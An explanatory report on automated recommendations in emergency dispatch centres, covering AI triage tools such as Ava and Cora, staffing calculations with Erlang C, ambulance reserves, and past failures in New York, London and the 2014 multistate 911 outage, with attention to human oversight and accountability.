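# Human oversight and accountability in AI-assisted emergency dispatch

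## What do automated systems recommend in an emergency dispatch centre?

Emergency dispatch centres answer calls to numbers such as 911, 999 or 112, decide what help each caller needs, and send it. They have used software for decades. Some of it only stores addresses and draws maps. This section covers software that makes recommendations, which a person then accepts or departs from.

Automated systems recommend how urgently to treat a call, where to direct the caller, such as to an ambulance crew, a nurse or a police desk, and how many call-takers and vehicles to have ready before calls come in. A dispatcher may be able to check an urgency recommendation against what the caller says and how they sound. If a staffing recommendation is wrong, the dispatcher sees the effect as a long queue, usually well after someone else has set the staffing level.

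### One medical call, from ringing to arrival

Suppose a man calls 911 because his 61-year-old wife has pressure in her chest and her skin has turned grey.

The first software to affect her ran before the call. It forecast the number of calls for that evening from past call volumes, and a planner used the forecast to decide how many call-takers would be on duty. That number is a capacity setting, which is any value that determines how much demand the service can handle, such as staff per shift, ambulances in reserve, or the queue length that triggers overflow to another centre. If the number of call-takers is too low, the husband has to wait for someone to answer.

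The National Emergency Number Association, a US professional body, asks dispatch centres to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. The magazine Mother Jones requested records from more than 100 US centres in early 2026, and nearly half of the 68 that had replied missed that standard in 2025. The duty manager, who is in charge of the dispatch room during a shift, can ask people to stay late but can't bring in staff who weren't scheduled.

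A call-taker answers, and the phone system supplies an approximate location. The call-taker confirms the address and types it into the computer-aided dispatch system (CAD), which holds the open incidents and the status of every vehicle. The call-taker then follows a question protocol, a script on the screen, and asks whether the patient is awake, whether she is breathing normally and whether she is clammy. Each answer determines the next question, and the full set of answers produces a code. The centre's managers and its medical director, the physician who approves clinical policy, have already decided what response each code gets. Her code would normally bring an ambulance with lights and sirens.

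If her husband had said "heartburn", the script might have followed a different branch. In some centres, that branch could have ended in a prompt for diversion, which means sending the caller to a service other than an immediate emergency response, such as a nurse line. The software works from what the call-taker typed, which depends on what the husband noticed and how the call-taker understood his account. Errors can enter at each of these steps before the software applies any rules.

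The incident appears in front of the dispatcher. CAD lists the free ambulances, commonly in order of distance or estimated travel time, and recommends the one at the top. The dispatcher may accept it, or may know that roadworks have closed the bridge and choose the next ambulance on the list. Choosing a different ambulance is an override, a human decision that departs from the software's recommendation. The call-taker stays on the line to give first-aid instructions and can raise the priority if the woman stops breathing. The crew treats her and drives her to hospital. Only the diagnosis there can show whether the priority was right, and the dispatch centre may never receive it.

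In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief, describes the police version in fewer steps. A human answers, enters information into a system, sets the priority and dispatches an officer. He writes that this core model has barely changed since the 1980s. His version leaves out everyone who acted before the call. The planner, the medical director and the company that supplied the software all shaped the woman's outcome. That company is the provider, and the body that uses the system, here usually the dispatch centre, is the deployer.

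### The trouble with "operator"

"Operator" often means the person at the console, but in contracts and statutes it often means the organisation that runs the system. The European Union's AI Act uses the word more broadly still, to include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A rule that "the operator must check the output" could therefore bind either a night-shift employee or a county government, and the difference matters greatly when deciding who is accountable for a death.

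"Dispatch centre" here means the organisation that answers emergency calls and sends help. The "call-taker" speaks to the caller and the "dispatcher" assigns vehicles. In many small centres one person does both jobs, and "dispatcher" then means that person.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The question protocol and most of the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system run on fixed rules that people wrote. The same answers always give the same code, so an investigator can trace a wrong code to the answer or table entry that produced it. Much of what the public would now call "the AI" in a dispatch room is this older kind of software.

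A statistical model learns its rule from past data, such as thousands of old calls with known outcomes supplied by a developer. It learns which patterns went with, say, cardiac arrest, and gives each new call a probability. Somebody has to choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms, so the choice is a policy decision, even if it is stored as a software setting. Forecasts of call volume are also statistical, though some are little more than an average of the same hour in previous weeks.

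Language-model assistants take in speech or text and produce text, often using a separate speech-recognition model to transcribe speech first. They can summarise a call, suggest a question or hold the whole conversation. Their characteristic error is a fluent but false sentence, which may not be traceable to any written rule.

"Automated triage" covers software of any of these types that estimates how urgent a call is or suggests a response. A lot of AI in dispatch centres does neither. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) lists a live transcription tool in use in Nashville since June 2024, and a program being tested in North Central Texas that alerts supervisors when a call-taker has handled several tragic calls or stayed a long time on a stressful one. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, promotes translation and transcription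 as ways to reduce miscommunication.

These tools are mostly clerical, but triage relies on their output. If a translation program turns "he can't breathe" into "he has a cold", the question protocol will apply its rules correctly and give the wrong code. CISA reports that real-time translation and transcription help call-takers in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, and elsewhere to process calls 70% faster, but that figure doesn't measure how often the translation was wrong.

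Centres commonly start with non-emergency calls, where a mistake does less harm. Orleans Parish instead began with 911 calls about vehicle accidents because it wanted a rapid return on its investment, according to a parish official in a fact sheet from NTIA. The official says the parish's tools include AI triage. Arlington County, Virginia, followed the more common order. Kane's *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (a PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a centre that answers 911 calls) describes the county's centre, which has 53 full-time employees for about 240,000 residents and answers both emergency and non-emergency calls. The centre applied machine learning to the non-emergency calls to relieve its staff.

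### How to say that a recommendation was wrong

Under-triage means giving a caller a lower priority than their condition warrants, as when a woman with chest pain waits two hours for a routine ambulance. Over-triage means giving a higher priority than the condition warrants, as when an ambulance is sent with lights and sirens to someone with a sprained ankle and can't go to anyone else for the next hour.

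Three further measures describe how a system performs over many calls. In an invented example, 1,000 people call, 20 of them about a cardiac arrest, and a model flags 67 calls, 18 of them correctly.

- Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system flags. The model caught 18 of the 20 arrests, so its sensitivity is 90%.
- Specificity is the share of other calls that it rightly leaves alone. It stayed silent on 931 of the 980 calls without an arrest, which is 95%.
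- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that turn out to be right. A call-taker who sees this model's alert is looking at a real arrest 18 times in 67, or 27% of the time.

The low last figure surprises people, given how good the other two look. It follows from how rare the condition is. If $p$ is the share of calls that are true emergencies, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \cdot p}{\text{sensitivity} \cdot p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

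When $p$ is 2%, this gives the 27% above. If the same model is used on a line where only 0.2% of calls are arrests, the PPV falls to about 3.5%, or roughly 28 false alerts for each true one. A provider can therefore quote an honest accuracy figure from one centre that is of very little use in predicting what staff at another will see.

Staff who receive 28 false alerts may well start to ignore them. Automation bias is the opposite problem, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. For example, a call-taker might hear a man struggling to breathe but still assign the call a low priority because that is what the screen shows.

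None of the three percentages fits a capacity setting very well. The error in a staffing forecast is an amount, such as two call-takers too few between six and nine in the evening. The harm is shared among everyone who called in those hours, and the record of any single call may show nothing unusual except a long wait.

### Ava and Cora in Snohomish County

Snohomish County 911, in Washington state, uses two products from Aurelian, a Seattle start-up. Ava answers the non-emergency line and talks to callers. Cora works alongside a human on 911 calls and never speaks to the caller.

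Ava started in late 2024. *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, by the television reporter Kim, puts its total at more than 200,000 calls, while KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* puts it at more than 220,000. Kim tested Ava with a mock complaint about a car in a fire lane. Ava answered immediately, took a name and address, asked a few follow-up questions and said that a dispatcher would review the call. The call took about three minutes. Callers can ask for a human, and Ava transfers any call it classes as a possible emergency.

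Ava's first day coincided with a severe storm. The non-emergency line received roughly 2,500 calls in 48 hours, triple the normal volume. Ava flagged 149 of them as potential emergencies and transferred them to dispatchers, including a call from a woman whose husband, who had an underlying health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors. Kim reports this as a success, and for that couple it presumably was. But calculating the PPV requires knowing how many of the 149 were real emergencies, and calculating the sensitivity also requires knowing how many emergencies were among the other 2,350 or so calls. The missed emergencies matter most for safety and are the hardest to count, since finding them means reviewing calls that the system treated as routine.

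The storm also shows how a centre's staffing can come to depend on a triage tool. The same staff answer both lines, and at three minutes a call, 2,500 calls would have kept between two and three people busy without a break for two days. A centre that relies on Ava can assign those people elsewhere or not hire them. It then needs a fallback, meaning a procedure for working without the automated system, in case Ava fails during a storm.

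Cora is newer, and KIRO 7 describes it as a pilot. It logs notes and addresses and brings up guidance for the type of emergency, so dispatchers don't have to search a binder. The centre's director, Kurt Mills, compares it to an assistant that ticks off information as the dispatcher collects it. According to KIRO 7, Cora does not replace protocol or tell dispatchers what to ask, but it does offer them questions specific to the emergency. The distinction between offering questions and telling dispatchers what to ask may hold in a calm call, but in a frantic one dispatchers are likely to ask the suggested question next, and a tick beside "address" gives them a reason to stop asking about the address.

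The human check comes at a different point for each tool. A dispatcher using Cora hears the caller and can notice that a tick is wrong. Nobody is listening when Ava classifies a call as routine, and a dispatcher reviews the call later. Intrado (2026), a US supplier of 911 technology, states that a person must expressly approve any real-world decision, such as sending a vehicle or closing an incident, before an AI system can carry it out. That describes Cora well enough but fits Ava poorly, because Ava's decision not to transfer a call takes effect before any human has looked at it.

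### How many centres use AI

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. This is the most recent US figure and comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers.

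The survey probably came from APCO International, an association of public-safety communications officials, and RapidSOS, which sells technology to dispatch centres. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) credits them with research that appeared within a day of Carey's article and lists the same favoured uses. If both articles describe one survey, the difference between 42% and two-thirds shows how much the result depends on whether centres "exploring" AI are counted.

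Even the 42% figure is imprecise, because it combines centres that have sat through a sales demonstration with centres where software answers the phone. The respondents were also individuals, and even if each of the 740 worked at a different centre, they would cover only about 12% of the roughly 6,000 in the country. Unless the organisers drew them at random, people with an interest in AI were more likely to reply. Intrado's own figure, that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, is a share of people instead of centres and comes from a company with products to sell.

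These surveys also depend on what centres are willing to disclose. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The evidence suggests that a large minority of US centres had at least tried AI by late 2026, mostly for transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The share that lets AI influence the priority of a 911 call is probably much smaller, and neither headline percentage measures it.

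## How is capacity calculated, and why can a small error leave callers waiting?

To set the number of call-takers for an evening, a planner forecasts the calls in each hour, multiplies by the time each call takes, chooses how quickly callers should get an answer, works out how many people that requires, and adds enough staff to cover breaks and absence. A spreadsheet can do all of this, and machine learning, if used, mainly helps with the forecast. Waits can grow much faster than call volume. In the example below, if calls exceed the forecast by 20%, the average wait more than triples. If two call-takers are also missing, it becomes about 35 times longer.

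### Forecasting the calls

Emergency call volume varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the season, so forecasts based on past calls are a usable guide. In *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT*, Fass and Ziou (2026) tested seven forecasting methods on about 600,000 ambulance calls to one Quebec centre between 2012 and 2017. They fitted the methods to the years up to 2016 and forecast daily totals for 2017. The most accurate was SARIMAX, a conventional statistical model that projects from recent values and the weekly cycle. Its average error was 6.25% one day ahead and 7.5% over a seven-day horizon.

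Queues depend more on the days with large forecast errors than on the average error. SARIMAX's one-day forecasts were off by more than 10%, in either direction, on 18.5% of days and by more than 20% on 1.4%. For seven-day forecasts, those shares rose to 26% and 4.8%. Planners often write rosters weeks ahead, so the seven-day figures are more relevant, though they probably still understate the errors planners face. Fass and Ziou also left out public holidays, when the centre took about 7% more calls than on other days and the daily count varied much more.

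Part of the forecast error is chance. If calls arrived independently around a known average of 273 a day, even a perfect forecast would be off by nearly 5% on a typical day. Real counts vary more. In *Means vs. Foundation Models for Emergency Call Forecasting*, Fass, Ziou and Auclair-Fortier (2026) calculated that the variance at the same centre was five times what independent arrivals would produce. Some of the excess comes from growth, the day of the week and winter, and a good model removes that predictable part.

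On this evidence, a large AI model adds little. In Fass and Ziou's tests, TimeGPT, which was pretrained on about 100 billion observations from other fields, did no better than a plain average of the previous seven days. Adding weather and population data barely changed the best seven-day result. Fass and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between TimeGPT and simple averages, but they tuned the averages on the same 2017 data they used to test them, which gives the averages an advantage. Both studies tested forecasts of daily totals, but a roster needs hourly forecasts. A centre can predict Saturday's total correctly and still put too many people on in the morning and too few at night.

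### From calls to call-takers

Handling time runs from the moment a call-taker answers until they are free for the next call. It includes "wrap time", which is spent finishing the notes after the call ends. The San Francisco Office of the Controller's *Department of Emergency Management* (2014), an analysis of staffing at the city's 911 centre, found that wrap time added about 20% to the length of a call. The centre answered roughly 2,900 emergency and non-emergency calls a day, or about 120 an hour.

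Suppose those 120 calls take 3 minutes each. That makes 360 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep six call-takers continuously busy. Engineers call this a load of 6 erlangs, after Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked out how telephone queues behave. Six call-takers would not be enough, because calls arrive unevenly and idle time at 7:02 can't be used to answer a rush at 7:05. The number of extra call-takers needed depends on the centre's target, which here is to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds.

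The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a caller finds every call-taker busy and has to wait:

$$C(c,a)=\frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of call-takers on duty and $a$ is the load in erlangs. The load is $a=\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of calls per unit of time and $h$ is the average handling time in the same unit. The sum runs over $k$, the number of busy call-takers, for every case in which at least one is free, and $c!$ means $c\times(c-1)\times\dots\times1$. The share of calls answered within a time $t$, and the mean wait $W$, follow from it:

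$$P(\text{wait}\le t)=1-C(c,a)\,e^{-(c-a)t/h} \qquad\qquad W=\frac{C(c,a)\,h}{c-a}$$

With ten call-takers, $C(10,6)$ is 0.101, so one caller in ten waits. The share answered within 15 seconds is $1-0.101\,e^{-4\cdot15/180}$, or 93%, and the mean wait is $0.101\cdot180/4$, or 4.6 seconds. Nine call-takers would answer only 85% of calls within 15 seconds, so the planner rosters ten.

Emergency lines often violate the formula's assumptions. The formula requires calls to arrive at random and independently, which fails when thirty drivers ring about the same crash. It also requires handling times to follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few very long ones, and the load to stay steady long enough for the queue to settle. Near full load, settling can take hours, so a brief surge delays callers less than the formula predicts while it lasts, but leaves a queue behind when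 it ends.

The last assumption is that nobody hangs up, which is far from true in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) reports that the police department received 2.95 million 911 calls in 2024 and answered 2.40 million. It doesn't explain why the other 19% went unanswered, but most of those callers presumably hung up, and anyone who called back is counted twice in the total.

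### One evening, recalculated

Erlang C accounts for calls clumping around a known average, but not for errors in that average or for staff who don't turn up. The table shows the example recalculated for both.

| Situation | Calls an hour | Call-takers | Share of time busy | Callers who wait at all | Answered within 15 s | Answered within 20 s | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 120 | 10 | 60% | 10% | 93% | 94% | 5 s |
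| Calls 20% above forecast | 144 | 10 | 72% | 25% | 80% | 81% | 16 s |
| Two call-takers absent | 120 | 8 | 75% | 36% | 70% | 71% | 32 s |
| Both | 144 | 8 | 90% | 70% | 34% | 36% | 158 s |

The extra calls alone add about 12 seconds to the mean wait, and the absences alone add about 28. Together they add 153.

The wait rises so sharply because the formula for $W$ divides by $c-a$, the number of call-takers left over once the work is covered. Only this spare capacity can clear a queue. The plan had 4 call-takers to spare. The extra calls used up 1.2 of them and the absences took 2 more, which left 0.8. Cutting spare capacity to a fifth makes the wait five times longer. The chance of having to wait at all also rose about sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. Together, these changes make the wait about 35 times longer, raising it from 4.6 seconds to 158. If one more call-taker went home, there would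 be 7.2 erlangs of work for 7 people, and the queue would grow until callers gave up or fewer calls came in.

The mean wait is also a poor guide to how long any one caller waits. In the second row, three-quarters of callers get an immediate answer, and the rest wait 64 seconds on average. So a caller who isn't answered within 15 seconds usually waits much longer, and extending the limit by five seconds would include very few more callers. Atlanta's actual figures follow the same pattern. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025), the city's centre answered 82.73% of calls within 15 seconds and only 84.88% within 20.

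Figures from Los Angeles give a rough idea of how load affects answer times. On 4 August 2025, the police department had 34 call-takers assigned to 911 over 24 hours, up from 24 on the same date a year earlier, and received slightly fewer calls. The share of calls answered within 15 seconds rose from 45% to 65%. On 14 August, it had 28 call-takers, up from 27 a year earlier, but calls rose 6% and the share fell from 47% to 44%. Other staff also helped with 911 calls on those days, so the comparison is imprecise.

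The department calculated with an Erlang formula that it needs 100 call-takers per 24 hours. Erlang C would probably predict an ever-growing queue with about a third of that number. In practice, the helpers and the callers who hang up keep the queue finite.

### What the US answering standard misses

The National Emergency Number Association's full standard, reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, says that in addition to the 90% target, centres "should" answer 95% of 911 calls within 20 seconds. The planned evening meets the 90% target but narrowly misses the 95% one. With an eleventh call-taker, 97% of calls would be answered within each time limit. The other three evenings in the table miss both targets.

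However, a centre judges itself on at least a full month of data, which can hide many bad hours. By the formula's figures, a centre that otherwise runs exactly as planned could have an hour like the one in the table's last row on 28 evenings in a 30-day month and still report 90%. About 2,600 people would have waited longer than 15 seconds in those hours alone. The standard allows a local authority to measure by the week or day, which would reveal some of these bad hours.

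Good monthly results are attainable. King County's *911 Call Statistics* reports results of roughly 95% to 98% across the 11 centres in and around Seattle for every month from October 2025 to September 2026.

The standard also has centres answer 911 calls first and non-emergency lines second. When a centre runs short of capacity, people who rang the non-emergency number therefore wait longest, including any who misjudged how ill they were.

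### Breaks, sickness and vacancies

A dispatch center needs far more call-takers on its payroll than it has on duty at any one time. APCO's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)*, a staffing worksheet, starts from 2,080 contracted hours a year and subtracts leave, sickness, training and breaks. San Francisco's controller's office found that these came to 874 hours, which left 1,206, or 58%. One post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so it needs about 7.3 employees, rather than the 4.2 a planner would calculate from contracted hours alone.

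This can leave a large staffing gap, as in Washington, DC. The Office of Unified Communications' *OUC Statement on DC 911 Operations Staffing* (2023) gives minimum levels, set with Erlang C, of 44 employees by day and 37 by night. If those are 12-hour shifts, filling them takes about 355,000 hours a year. The agency had 180 employees for this work, who would supply about 217,000 hours at San Francisco's rate of availability. DC's leave rules may be less generous than San Francisco's, and overtime fills some of the difference, but a correct Erlang calculation is of limited use if a centre can't fill the shifts it requires.

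### Ambulances: where they wait and how many stay back

A call-taker can answer a call from anywhere in the county, but an ambulance 40 minutes away is little use to someone who isn't breathing, so planners forecast ambulance demand by place as well as by hour. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026) describes a method that first estimates how often calls arrive in large zones, which have enough past calls to give a reliable rate. It then divides each zone into small squares to show where the calls tend to come from. The squares must be small enough to show where patients are, but not so small that the model becomes unwieldy. Planners can then use simulated calls to compare response times with ambulances at different waiting points.

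The best waiting points change during a shift, because each ambulance that leaves takes cover away from the area around it. Software may then suggest moving another ambulance there. The review *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* describes a simulation by Granberg and colleagues that showed dispatchers the likely state of the fleet 30 to 60 minutes ahead, with a predicted response time for each zone. Dispatchers can question a forecast like that more easily mid-shift than they can question the number of ambulances held in reserve.

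A reserve is a rule that keeps the last one, two or three free ambulances for the most serious calls. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swedish regions that together have 32 ambulances at peak hours. Dispatchers there typically keep one ambulance free for a priority 1 call, which gets lights and sirens, so the patients who wait for the next free ambulance are mostly priority 2.

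An invented fleet of ten ambulances illustrates the trade-off. Each job takes an hour on average, and each hour brings two critical calls and four less urgent ones. Critical patients go to the front of any queue. The figures use assumptions like those in Erlang C and ignore distance.

| Ambulances held in reserve | Critical calls that find none free | Mean wait for a less urgent patient |
|---|---|---|
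| 0 | 10% | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 3.7% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 1.4% | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 0.6% | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3 hours |

With no reserve, one critical patient in ten has to wait for a crew to finish another job. Holding back one ambulance removes most of that risk and adds two minutes to the wait for less urgent patients. Holding back a fourth prevents a delay for about one critical call in 300, but adds an average of two and a half hours to the wait for less urgent patients, because the six ambulances left for ordinary work are then busy almost all the time. With five in reserve, the queue of less urgent patients would never clear.

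How large a reserve to keep is a judgement about whose delay matters more, and it depends on how good the triage is. Only patients whose calls are coded as urgent enough benefit from the reserve. If the centre under-triages a heart attack, that patient waits with everyone else while an ambulance is held for a more serious call that may not come.

### How a setting comes to be wrong

A capacity estimate may rely on old data. In January 2014, San Francisco's controller used calls from fiscal years 2008 to 2012 to advise the centre to cut its minimum number of call-takers, particularly between 1 and 7 in the morning. That advice may well have been sound for 2012 call volumes, but the model left out any growth since then. Fass and Ziou's error figures imply about 300 calls a day in 2017, so a roster built on the six-year average of 273 would have been roughly 10% short. Even a current average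 can mislead. Los Angeles based its staffing estimate on 332 calls an hour, which is close to the average across every hour of the year and does not reflect call volume on a real evening.

A forecast based on past calls may be wrong because the callers have changed. The City of Sacramento's *Audit of the 911 Emergency Communications Center* records that the centre began taking calls from mobile phones, and a centre's past data can contain little about such callers. In King County, texts rose from 0.25% of total calls in 2019 to 1.29% in 2025, and a text exchange may well take longer than a phone conversation. Forecasts based on ordinary years also don't account for a pandemic, and ambulance calls in the Australian state of Victoria went unanswered during one.

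The handling time may be a guess. An earlier consultancy study of the San Francisco centre asked staff how long calls took and tried three different estimates instead of measuring. If the planner in the worked example had left out wrap time, and calls really took 3.6 minutes instead of 3, the ten call-takers would answer 79% of calls within 15 seconds, with a mean wait of 20 seconds. This is slightly worse than the effect of 20% more calls. Borrowing a figure from another centre is even riskier. NFPA Journal (2023) reports an average processing time of nearly 7 minutes at US centres that followed no standard, against 1 minute 18 seconds at those that followed a standard from the NFPA, a fire-protection association. A centre that buys an AI tool could make the same mistake by reducing its handling time by the saving the provider promised before checking that the saving is real.

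A centre may have chosen its target to fit its budget. If the example centre settled for 85% within 15 seconds, it could drop from ten call-takers to nine and save about seven salaries. The mean wait would rise from 5 seconds to 12 on a normal evening, which few people would notice, but from 16 seconds to 43 on an evening with 20% more calls. This kind of shortage doesn't show up in vacancy rates, because centres count vacancies against authorised positions, which APCO defines as the posts the budget allows. Vacancies are common even so. Axios' *Most U.S. emergency call centers are understaffed* cites a 2023 survey in which 271 of 774 centres had at least 30% of their posts empty. A centre also can't correct the error quickly, since a new recruit in Los Angeles takes about a year to qualify.

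Callers can also wait longer because someone set a threshold years ago and forgot it. Suppose a centre passes calls to a neighbouring one when ten callers are waiting. With ten call-takers and 3-minute calls, the tenth caller in the queue waits about 3 minutes. If the centre later cuts its night shift to five call-takers, the tenth caller waits about 6 minutes. The software still works as configured, and the duty manager may not know the threshold exists until someone investigates a death or a statistical alarm on waiting times.

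## What happened when capacity or allocation settings were wrong?

The five systems in this section were a set of planning formulas, an early dispatch program, a counter, a recorded phone menu and a staffing level. None was a modern AI system, but a machine-learning forecast or triage tool would feed the same kinds of settings, and most of these failures are extensively documented. In each case, firefighters, crews, call-takers or callers ran into the problem before those who could change the setting did so. The correction took six hours in the 2014 US outage and about 20 months in Victoria.

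### New York: closing fire companies by formula

In the 1960s, New York's fire alarms rose much faster than its fire service grew. The city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for military analysis, to work out where to put its fire companies (a company is a fire engine or ladder truck with its crew). From 1972, the city closed or moved dozens of companies, many of them in poor, crowded parts of the Bronx and Brooklyn where fires were most frequent. The setting in this case was the number of companies serving each area. RAND's analysts advised on it, and the fire chief, John O'Hagan, and the mayor's office made the decisions.

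RAND judged a deployment mainly by how long the first trucks would take to arrive. In 1973, two of its researchers, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, published a rule of thumb for this, the square-root law:

$$D \approx k\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}}$$

Here $D$ is the average distance from a fire to the nearest free company, $A$ is the size of the area, $n$ is the number of companies free to respond, and $k$ is a constant that depends on the street layout. When $n$ is large, losing one company barely changes the distance, so closures look least harmful in areas with many companies. Suppose a district has ten companies and closes two. If all ten are free, the average distance rises by 12%. If six are out at fires, the closures cut the free companies from four to two, and the distance rises by 41%.

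Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the closures' most persistent critics, argued in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) and earlier work that RAND's method of comparing closures assumed fire companies were available when, in the worst-hit districts, they often weren't. They also objected to using travel time as the measure, because it doesn't reflect how much burns or how many crews a large fire needs. In their account, the closures let fires destroy whole blocks, and displacing the residents damaged public health for years. Joe Flood added in *The Fires* (2010) that RAND's travel times came from a crude exercise in which crews timed their own runs with stopwatches, and that the analysts concluded from those times that traffic hardly mattered.

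The modellers' defence is that the city had already decided to save money and wanted to know where cuts would do the least harm. Fires were increasing before the first closure, landlords were abandoning buildings, and the city's near-bankruptcy in 1975 brought further cuts that did not come from any formula. Flood's own reporting supports part of this defence, because he describes officials sparing fire companies in politically influential neighbourhoods regardless of the analysis.

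The modellers chose the measure, which probably made closures in busy districts look safer than they were, and the politicians chose the budget and the exemptions. Nobody can now say how much of the damage each choice caused, because arson, abandonment and the closures hit the same blocks in the same years. Firefighters and residents saw the trouble at once, but reversing a closure took a long fight. When the city closed Engine Company 212 in Brooklyn in 1975, residents occupied the firehouse for more than a year before they got a company back. The first closures did not harm O'Hagan's career, and in 1973 the mayor made him fire commissioner as well as chief.

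### London: the nearest ambulance, according to the computer

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using a new computer-aided dispatch system across the whole city. Control room staff had previously chosen which ambulance to send, but the new system made most of those choices by sending the nearest free vehicle. It got each ambulance's location from tracking equipment and its availability from buttons that crews pressed in the cab, and both were often wrong.

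Errors in the program's records led to more errors. When the program had the wrong location for an ambulance, it sent a distant crew, or sent two crews to one patient. Patients waited, so their families rang again, and some of those calls went into the system as new incidents. The software also displayed a warning whenever its records didn't match. Staff fell behind in clearing these warnings, and the program kept allocating vehicles using uncorrected records.

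The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes the resulting 48 hours of chaos, in which calls disappeared, an answering machine picked up others, and some ambulances took several hours to arrive. Tech Monitor reported about 600 more calls than the usual 2,300 on Monday, which made it look as though a surge had overwhelmed the service. Two days after the launch, Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley blamed "exceptional circumstances" in Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

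The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) instead attributed much of the increase to people ringing back about ambulances that hadn't arrived, so the delays had helped to create the surge. On those two days the computer had mostly worked as its designers intended, without crashing, but it was using bad information.

The system did crash on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out and never released it. After about three weeks the memory ran out, and staff went back to pen and paper.

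The service's managers had chosen the allocation method and the launch date. The inquiry found that they had rushed in an incomplete system with known technical problems, The Independent reported. Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) summarises a radio interview in which Page, the ambulance chief who led the inquiry, criticised the managers for not listening to what staff had observed. The board could have delayed the launch. Its chairman, Jim Harris, resigned when the report came out and accepted responsibility for the board's failure. In an interview summarised in Learning on Screen's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he also argued that the board had questioned the managers properly and that they had assured it that the system and the staff were ready.

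The harm to patients is less clear than the disruption. Union representatives said that people had died. On the day the report came out, The Independent wrote that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, and that the inquiry team was unlikely to name patients whose deaths the breakdown might have contributed to. The figure isn't a count of deaths caused by the system, because an ambulance service can give evidence about a death it did nothing to cause. Bottomley told MPs that the inquiry had found "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993). The chief executive had already resigned in October.

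### The 2014 US outage: a counter reaches its limit

Intrado, a supplier of 911 technology, ran software in Englewood, Colorado, that directed emergency calls to dispatch centres in several states. For centres on an older type of phone line, the software numbered each call in sequence, up to a maximum that Intrado had set. At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April 2014, the count reached that maximum, and the software stopped passing calls to those centres.

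IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* puts the limit at 40 million calls. An official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, called the limit "arbitrary", according to Urgent Communications' *Multistate 911 outage could lead to changes in emergency-calling regulations, operations*. Anyone who knew the limit and the usual daily number of calls could have estimated when the counter would reach it.

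According to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), the first alarms went off at Englewood an hour after the counter stopped. The monitoring software ranked them "low level" because that was the default and Intrado's system administrator had accepted it. Thousands more alarms followed, but the software bundled them into a summary and the staff didn't grasp what they meant. Intrado had a second facility in Miami that could have taken over, but the low ranking prevented the automatic switch.

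Other organisations had clearer evidence. At 1:35 a.m., a dispatch centre in Washington state told Frontier, a local phone company, that some 911 calls weren't getting through. AT&T, whose own network was working, inferred from signalling data that calls were failing inside Intrado's network. TCS, a company that supplied routing instructions for 911 calls on Comcast's network, had an alarm that compared the number of calls Comcast had sent with the number of callers' locations that dispatch centres were looking up. The number of lookups was far lower, and TCS warned Comcast at 2:45.

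CenturyLink, which ran Washington's 911 network and used Intrado as a contractor, also told Intrado that its customers had lost service. CenturyLink says it did so at about 1 a.m., while the FCC's main timeline lists it at around 2 a.m. Engineers at both companies then spent hours working on the theory that a separate outage in Oregon had the same cause. At about 6 a.m. Intrado found the fault and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost immediately.

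By then, 81 dispatch centres in seven states had lost over 6,600 calls, and more than 11 million people had been at risk of not getting through. Neighbouring centres in Washington might once have covered for each other, but they relied on the same facility and were down at the same time. An outage that blocks incoming calls can look much like a quiet shift to dispatch staff. The centres in the affected part of California noticed nothing that night and learned of the outage from FCC investigators.

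The FCC found that nobody appeared to have died. Lesser harm is hard to rule out because no dispatcher heard the missed calls. Benton Institute's *FCC Fines CenturyLink and Intrado $17.4 Million For Multi-State 911 Outage* says some were reportedly about domestic violence.

The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage and that the companies had been too slow to notify the dispatch centres. CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million, and Intrado, whose counter had reached its limit, agreed to pay $1.4 million. The difference suggests that hiring a contractor did little to reduce CenturyLink's responsibility.

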